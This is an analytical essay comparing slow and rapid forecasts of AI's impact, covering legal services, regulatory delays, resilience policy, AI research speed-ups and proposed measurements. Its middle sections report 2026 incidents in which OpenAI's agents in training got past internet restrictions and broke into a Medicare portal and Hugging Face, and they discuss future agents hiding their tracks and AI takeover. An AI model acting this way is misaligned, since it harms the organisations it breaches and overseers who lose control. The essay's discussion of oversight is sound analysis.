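Most states also limit who may share in legal fees, so lawyers have to own and finance the firms that serve clients. An AI start-up therefore can't easily raise money from investors and open a law firm.

AI could still lower the cost of legal services by taking over lawyers' non-legal work. In a 2017 study that Curl and colleagues cite, lawyers charged an average of $260 an hour but collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. They spent much of the rest finding clients and doing administrative work. If AI doubled their paid hours, they could halve their rate and earn the same, provided there were enough clients.

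A lawsuit creates a different problem, because both sides can use the same tools. Suppose winning is worth *V* dollars, each side's chance of winning is its share of all the legal work, and each unit of work costs *c* dollars. A side that does *x* units against its opponent's *y* expects to gain

V × x / (x + y) − c × x

If each side chooses the amount of work that is best for it, each spends a quarter of the amount in dispute (V / 4), whatever a unit of legal work costs (*c*). In a $1 million dispute, that is $250,000 each. If AI made legal work a hundred times cheaper, each side would do a hundred times as much of it and spend the same. Real cases depend partly on the facts, and courts often limit the length of filings, so clients would probably save something.

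Curl and colleagues cite the search for evidence before a trial as a precedent. Digital files and search software could have made it cheaper, but they also let each side demand far more documents or overwhelm its opponent with them. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show how much of the increase was due to digitization.

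Under the same formula, lawyers would still hurry to adopt AI. If only one side's work became ten times cheaper, that side would win ten times out of eleven. The fastest law firms therefore set the pace of adoption, as Alexander says, but their clients lose the advantage once the other side catches up. Some opponents may be unable to catch up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help* quotes a former law-firm manager who fears that rich clients will get tools that poorer people and their lawyers cannot afford.

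A contested case still has to wait for a judge, however quickly the lawyers work. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Moving all American spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. If cases doubled and capacity rose by 30%, then for every 100 cases the courts decide now, another 70 would join the backlog each year. After three years, clearing the backlog would take more than a year and a half, even if no new cases arrived.

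Judges could use AI to work faster, and an early report suggests it is helping Brazilian courts close cases. But Curl and colleagues want people to keep making the decisions, which they present as a value judgement rather than a prediction. A country that let AI decide small claims would avoid much of the delay.

### Other professions and the effect of reform

Few professions have all of these obstacles:

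| Work | Licence or ownership rules | Opponents with the same tools | Whose decision it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Strict | Yes | A judge |
| Wills | Strict | Rarely | The client |
| Medical treatment | Strict | No, though hospitals and insurers dispute bills | A doctor and the patient |
| Company audits | Strict | No | The auditor who signs |
| Advertising | Light | Yes, competing for the same attention | The client |
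| Bookkeeping | Light | No | The client |

Alexander's claim fits bookkeeping best, because a single firm that uses AI well can force its rivals to match its price or lose customers. Advertising agencies would also adopt AI quickly, but much of the benefit could disappear as they all produced more advertisements for the same readers. In medicine and auditing, better AI can shorten the preparation, but a licensed person still has to approve the result. Wills could become cheaper soon if the rules allowed it, because they seldom involve an opponent or a judge.

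Reform can remove some of these limits. In the 1960s, American nurses and doctors created the job of nurse practitioner, which let nurses do work that only doctors had done. Seven states have created a similar tier of legal workers below lawyers, and ten more are considering it. Judges can also appoint neutral experts, which gives the two sides less reason to pay for competing ones. But removing only one limit may make another worse. If AI companies could help everyone file a lawsuit, judges would have even more cases to decide.

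Fast adopters sometimes force reform. Curl and colleagues note that Uber and Airbnb accepted fines and grew so quickly that lawmakers had little choice but to legalize what they were doing. An AI company could try the same with legal advice, but it could not make judges decide cases sooner.

Arizona and Utah both loosened their rules on law firms, with different results. Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own them, and the number of businesses operating under the new rules rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025, nearly doubling every year. Their share of the market may have grown much more slowly, since these figures count businesses rather than clients. Utah let businesses seek exemptions from its rules. Its supreme court later made exemptions harder to get, although the state's regulator had received only 20 complaints in total. The number of exempted businesses in Utah fell from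 39 to 11 over the same three years, even though they could buy the same AI as businesses in Arizona.

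## How much time each view gives institutions to correct harms

Slow adoption is frustrating for people who need cheaper legal help, but it also gives courts, regulators and firms more time to notice what AI does wrong and correct it. Suppose a tool for screening loan applications wrongly rejects some people. Regulators take *T* months to notice the problem, agree on a rule and enforce it, and use of the tool doubles every *d* months. By the time they act, the number of people it wrongs each month has grown by a factor of

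2^(T / d)

If regulators take 36 months to act and use doubles every 30 months, which is roughly how fast AI's share of American work hours has been growing, the monthly harm grows 2.3-fold in that time. It grows 64-fold if use doubles every six months, provided there are enough applicants for use to grow that much.

Slow adoption offers much less protection from harms that don't depend on how many people use AI. A single criminal can attack a hospital's computers with a newly released model, and an AI laboratory's own agents can do damage before anyone outside has access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. They accepted that regulators might step in too late if adoption were very rapid, but had seen no examples of this in consequential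 tasks.

### Many defences instead of one

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build up what they call "resilience", society's capacity to deal with harm, before the harm occurs. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails to steal passwords. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, it can't distinguish an advertisement from a fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training.

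Several defences can stop far more attacks than one if they fail independently. If each of four defences misses 20% of attacks, only 0.16% of attacks get past them all. But if a new model can defeat all four for the same reason, four are hardly better than one. How well resilience would work against very capable AI depends largely on how often defences fail together.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to have better information, through more research on how criminals use AI, reports of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. They prefer these measures because such measures would help whichever view of AI is right. They don't think governments should base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, since forecasters have no similar past events to work from.

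"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, its term for rules that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences for building advanced models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The paper argues that if only a few companies could supply models, a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it, and a single leak could undo the whole policy.

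Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two views of AI sometimes require opposite policies. Open models promote competition and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging open models while preparing to change course. Changing course would be difficult because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

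### Attackers do not have to reorganize

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor defended this policy in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responding to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought it dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while their separate argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. So even if they are right that offices will take decades to change, institutions can't assume they will have decades to prepare for attacks.

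Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that defenders can keep up comes mostly from computer security. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that such transitions are painless. When the first internet worms appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Today, schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

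Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would gain much time. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They therefore think the urgent task is to strengthen defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

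But Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience also has a timing problem, because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools to act together. They say the US federal government is bad at this, and blame decades of accumulated procedures and opportunities to block decisions. The institutions that must build resilience are thus often as slow as the ones that hold back AI adoption. A school district that needs five years to adopt an AI tutor may need just as long to secure its computers, and attackers can use a new model in the meantime.

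### What the rapid view wants in place early

In *AI 2027*, outside institutions have even less time, because OpenBrain at first keeps its best models for its own research. A regulator who waited to see how customers used each model would be studying an older system than the ones OpenBrain was using internally.

Alignment is the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. In the joint statement in Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept that other controls can manage weak AI even if this problem remains unsolved. But they expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider it extremely important to solve alignment for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the other controls. The two sides could therefore agree that a safeguard worked on one model but disagree about whether it would work on the next.

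Both camps support audits and public reporting, but timing matters more under the rapid view. The joint statement calls for independent auditors to examine systems during training as well as at the end, and for companies to quickly disclose new capabilities and safety incidents. An audit just before release would come too late to prevent harm from a company's internal use of the model. The *AI 2027* writers would consider letting AI make important decisions only after developers had rigorously shown that it was aligned or under adequate control.

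A person can worry that institutions will have too little time without expecting superintelligence soon. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply that appeared before the July breach of Hugging Face, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". The main danger it describes is that AI could help someone engineer a pathogen, and a single success could be a catastrophe. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. That is a good reason to think the danger can be reduced, but the screening has to be in place before the first serious attempt.

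### Two breaches and how long they took to surface

In 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing repeatedly accessed outside systems without permission. These incidents are a useful test of response times, because the best-documented breaches involved agents running on models that OpenAI had not released.

One breach affected a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives the dates. Another affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

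| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | June 18 | July 11 |
| OpenAI noticed | August | July 19 |
| OpenAI told those affected | September 10 | By July 21 |
| Detailed public account | October 6, at a parliamentary hearing | August 26, in OpenAI's report |
| Total time | 110 days | 46 days |

The Australian parliament acted quickly once the government learned of the breach, holding a hearing 26 days later. But the government had known nothing about it for 84 days after the access. OpenAI had sent its warning to a publicly listed email address. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents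 by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review earlier incidents. By October it had notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' behaviour. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025, so some incidents could have gone unnoticed for most of a year.

OpenAI had a chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, one team at the company saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 did not understand its wider significance. Staff repaired the affected system, and the company resumed its tests. The slow diffusion of AI could not have helped here, because the information had not spread even within OpenAI.

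On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that the agents were its own. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Other firms that wanted to check their own defences had to wait until late August for a full account.

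Still, OpenAI responded faster after these failures. Kwon said the company had begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorized use of the internet. This let it alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is good evidence that an organization can learn quickly from harm it has noticed. The Medicare breach also did limited harm, since OpenAI said its agents had not accessed any personal health records. But an agent that damaged a hospital's systems might do irreparable harm within 48 hours.

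### Pausing at the source

A developer can also gain time by stopping work on its models. After the July breach, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models it meant to deploy, Axios reported. It held back its largest planned run until August 28, 39 days after it linked its agents to the attack.

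No legislature could have imposed a pause that quickly, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. On September 20, about three weeks after the largest run went ahead, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions again. OpenAI stopped that run and, by September 25, had said it would pause other tool-using training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents. Either way, the August measures had not solved the problem, though OpenAI stopped its work much sooner the second time.

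### Security failure or warning

The incidents convinced some writers that it was too late for gradual correction. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argued that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. The article was aimed at people who dismiss AI's dangers in general, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not. It also quoted a more specific worry from Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She doubted that people would get another warning this clear, because future agents could hide their tracks better and companies could cover up the problem.

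Cotra's worry is a serious objection to relying on correction. Investigators were able to reconstruct the attack because the agents left tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing. If more capable agents left fewer traces, institutions might get worse at noticing harm just as it became more serious.

Many security specialists instead blamed the incidents on companies neglecting basic precautions. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to combine the two readings in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter. They agree that OpenAI had not protected its systems adequately and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think the problem of controlling agents is solved. They are "cautiously optimistic" that methods of control can keep pace with more capable AI if companies and governments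 invest enough in research, turning that research into usable tools, and getting organizations to adopt them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They propose standards for how those companies are run to "pace the frontier", a phrase they take from Amodei's call to slow AI development. These measures are stricter than one might expect from the original essay, which relied mostly on market forces to keep AI under control. OpenAI already had strong commercial reasons to avoid a public scandal, but it had failed to use methods that Narayanan and Kapoor consider well known.

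The incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in the original essay that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. At Hugging Face, the agents took access that nobody had given them. The argument still applies to a bank deciding whether to let an agent approve loans, but it is little reassurance about an agent that can break into the bank's systems during a test.

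The evidence for resilience itself is stronger. Incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2025, would have addressed much of the delay in Australia. The attack on Hugging Face also supports their warning that restrictions can hurt defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not defend itself with the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models and had to use Chinese ones. The US government had required the two companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. Soon afterwards, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools, although Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort.

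OpenAI also moved closer to the rapid view's concern about time. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, introduced a new system for reporting them, and warned that AI development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". Both camps want reforms like a reporting system, but the warning implies that reporting alone might not be enough.

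### Laws that take years to apply

Legislatures work on a much longer schedule. Illinois enacted a law on the most advanced AI models in July 2026, but its audits don't begin until 2028, at least 17 months later. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, then postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to The National Law Review, some now apply from December 2027, about three and a half years after the act's adoption, and others from August 2028, about four years after.

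Such delays can be reasonable if AI spreads slowly. Regulators need time to hire staff, and companies need time to work out how to comply. If use doubled every 30 months, it would grow to about 2.6 times its original level in the three and a half years before a rule applied. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that early rules can lock in categories that soon make little sense. For instance, a law might treat everything an insurer does with AI as high-risk, including the software that reads scanned forms.

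The Illinois timetable is harder to defend for dangerous capabilities. If widely available models are only a few months behind the best ones, whatever the best models could do when Illinois passed its law will be available to almost anyone long before the first audit. In *AI 2027*, progress from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, and the 17-month wait is nearly twice as long. Someone who expects progress that fast would want auditors and emergency powers in place before there was clear evidence that they were needed.

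A narrower law might work faster. Australia's government is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Officials wouldn't have to decide in advance which uses of AI are dangerous, and companies could begin reporting as soon as the rule took effect. But the rule would shorten only the delay between a company noticing a breach and reporting it. OpenAI's agents were inside the Medicare portal at least six weeks before the company found out, so even a same-day report would have come at least six weeks after the access.

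## Which measurements would tell the two views apart

A result helps decide between two forecasts only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Most benchmark scores in 2026 don't meet this condition. Both camps wrote in Asterisk that AI might soon match experts even on benchmarks meant to track progress towards AGI, including ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation behind that benchmark, scored the best model below 1% in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. This large rise isn't evidence against either view, because both camps had said it was possible.

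Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But a person can also expect human-level AI later because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Epoch AI describes this doubt as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize.

Early adoption figures also do little to tell the two views apart, because adoption grows almost identically at first whether a technology will end up doing a tenth of office work or nine-tenths.

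### How AI 2027 has scored

In February 2026, the scenario's writers graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each measure a pace. If the scenario had a measure rising by ten points in a year and it rose by five, its pace would be 50%. The overall pace was about 65%, but individual results varied widely:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
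|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The length of coding tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace the writers' model predicted, but at only 66% of the pace shown in their published graph. The graph contained an error.

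The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. In August, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had also dropped some predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only about a fifth as much as predicted, so part of the increase in the estimate probably came from the change in method.

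Nearly everything the group graded concerns what AI companies build, spend or are worth. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a pace of 100% on all these measures without expecting hospitals to change any sooner. Revenue is the main exception because it requires customers.

The scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year at the end of 2026, and Anthropic already takes in about $68 billion a year. The writers' model also projected that agents would by then complete coding tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports METR's estimate that companies' best internal models could manage tasks of three to four hours in early 2026. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach about 20 hours by the end of the year, far short of the 120 hours in three working weeks. Customers are therefore paying more than projected for agents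 that seem less capable than projected. This is modest evidence against very slow adoption, though a firm can pay for agents without reorganizing around them.

### The speed-up of AI research

The worst grade was the 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026 the writers reversed that verdict.

The new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They were confident that faster growth in training compute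 had not caused the acceleration, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is consistent, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A cruder calculation gives a lead of about two months. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI, a level the scenario reaches around January 2027.

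Either way, the result surprised them. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

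That is a large revision to base on one company, and METR's estimate is fragile:

- Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.
- METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
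- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Still, METR had access to evidence that nobody else outside the company had. Its staff judged it plausible, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. KSL adds that METR thought the company's public report understated the acceleration. Outside forecasters had underestimated it too. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a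 speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The finding should change Narayanan and Kapoor's views less than it changed Lifland and Kokotajlo's. Narayanan already expected AI to help most with improvements that a computer can check, and Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. But he and Kapoor have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. If the acceleration continued and extended to open-ended research, they would have good reason to be less confident.

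### Persuasion and elections

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Researchers can test both predictions without waiting for the economy to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that human limits are severe enough in only a few real-world tasks for AI to far surpass people, as it did in chess.

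*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The human persuaders were trained and the margin was large, but the donors did not clearly act against their own interest, since they may care about the cause and be glad they gave.

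The narrow prediction has therefore not been disproved, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker, because persuasion seems to be a task at which AI can far outperform trained people. A fairer test of the prediction would let participants take either $10 or $5 for themselves while an AI system or an experienced salesperson tried to talk them into taking the $5. If 30% gave in to the AI and 10% to the salespeople, the prediction would have failed.

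Forecasting is harder to test because even a perfect forecaster is often wrong. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If events have a true chance of 70%, someone who always says 70% will average 0.21, and someone who always says 60% will average 0.22. Luck affects individual scores so much that it would take about 340 independent questions for this gap to reach twice its standard error, far more than the number of national elections in a year.

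In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that its best human forecasters were still ahead of the best language model, but that result is too old to be more than weak evidence about today's models. A new comparison would also have to specify which tools people may use, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, better AI can improve human forecasts too. If the human team could consult the leading model, it could copy the model's answers and never do much worse, so the prediction could hardly fail.

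### Tests built for the purpose

Narayanan and Kapoor's most useful proposal involves the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), their system for running benchmarks on AI agents. Their guide describes a plan to turn HAL into an early-warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They consider that level of capability necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. Knowing when agents reach it would make the slower forecast much easier to test. For example, while agents can't handle insurance claims reliably, an insurer's slow adoption isn't evidence about whether organizations hold AI back. Once agents can, each year of delay would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and rapid change would count against it.

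In April 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. These tasks are closer than problems with an answer key to the work firms would want to hand over, but they are expensive to repeat, which makes reliability hard to measure. Showing with reasonable confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. At an assumed $3,000 a run, that would cost $900,000 for a single task. Projects like CRUX are therefore more useful for finding out that agents can do something than for showing that they do it dependably.

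In November 2025, the two camps wrote in Asterisk that they were working together on metrics to distinguish their two futures in advance, and told readers to "stay tuned". Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their newsletter's most important essays, which runs to August 2026, includes no such metrics. This is only weak evidence that none were published, since the joint statement itself appeared outside the newsletter. The camps have kept building separate measures, with one side working on reliability and the other on the speed-up of research.

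Expert panels could help if organizers asked them better questions. A RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, drafted mostly by language models under human direction and review, describes how unstable expert forecasts have been. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, a shift large enough to make the forecast a poor measure.

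They recommend asking conditional questions instead. An organizer could ask, "If agents can complete week-long office tasks 99% of the time by 2028, what share of work hours will firms give them by 2030?" Someone who answers 5% expects firms to adopt agents slowly, and someone who answers 50% does not. If two people give the same answer but still disagree about how much work agents will do in 2030, they must disagree about what agents will be able to do.

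### A measurement for each crux

Neither side has published figures for most of the six cruxes, so the expectations below are inferences from their writing. The thresholds in the last two columns are proposals that neither side has endorsed.

| Crux and measure | Latest reading | Slower forecast, 2030 | Faster forecast, 2028 | Proposed result that should move Narayanan and Kapoor | Proposed result that should move the *AI 2027* writers |
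|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is history a guide? Firms reporting higher productivity from AI | Nine in ten executives report no effect over three years | Modest gains in many firms | Large gains in most firms | Most firms report gains of 10% or more by 2029 | Most firms still report none in 2030 |
| How far has AI spread? Work time saved | About 2% | About 6% | AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs | 10% by the end of 2028 | Under 4% in 2030 |
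| Do safety requirements hold? Consequential decisions with no human check | No good data | Rare | Common where AI is safer than people | Regulators and insurers accept them in several fields by 2028 | Almost none in 2030, though AI outperforms professionals in trials |
| Can AI do the work of adoption? Time from first login to full use | No systematic data; projects often need engineers for months | Still years for most large firms | Weeks or months | Under three months at typical firms with old software, without the vendor's engineers | Labour falls by 90% but the total time barely changes |
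| Does AI research compound? Speed-up due to AI | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | Levels off for lack of real-world data | Still rising, with AI doing nearly all the research | Above 3 for a year, including on open-ended research | Below 2 at the end of 2028 |
| Who sets the pace? Market share of firms built around AI | No reliable figure | Small outside software | Rising fast in office services | 10% of accounting or insurance by 2030 | Under 2% of both in 2030 |

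Time saved is an example of how to choose a threshold. The time that American workers say AI saves them has been growing by about 27% a year. At that rate, it would reach nearly 5% by the end of 2028 and about 6% by early 2030. Reaching 10% by the end of 2028 would be twice the trend, which is hard to explain if people are only getting used to chatbots. The faster forecast's entry comes from the scenario, in which AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that would happen around August 2028.

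Most of these results mean little without a measure of what agents could do at the time. Suppose workers save only 3% of their time by using AI in 2030. If agents still fail at one office task in five, *AI 2027* was wrong about capabilities, but we still won't know how fast firms would adopt a reliable agent. If agents have completed the same tasks 99% of the time since 2027, the low figure is strong evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations adopt AI slowly.

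Both sides also have ways to explain a failed prediction. Because the AI Futures Project's forecasts now exclude deliberate slowdowns, the group could attribute a late result to pauses like OpenAI's. One remedy would be not to count the months when companies held back their best models. If firms stop supervising their agents, Narayanan and Kapoor could say those firms ignored good advice, unless the two researchers state in advance how many such firms would make their prediction wrong.

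Half the rows in the table lack a usable reading, and some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The Census Bureau could use its regular business survey to ask firms that use AI whether any of their systems act without a person's approval, and how many weeks their latest AI project spent waiting for a decision. Measuring the speed-up of research is harder because it requires laboratories to open their records. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was already leading 26% of the company's research in August, so AI could cross that threshold well before 2028.
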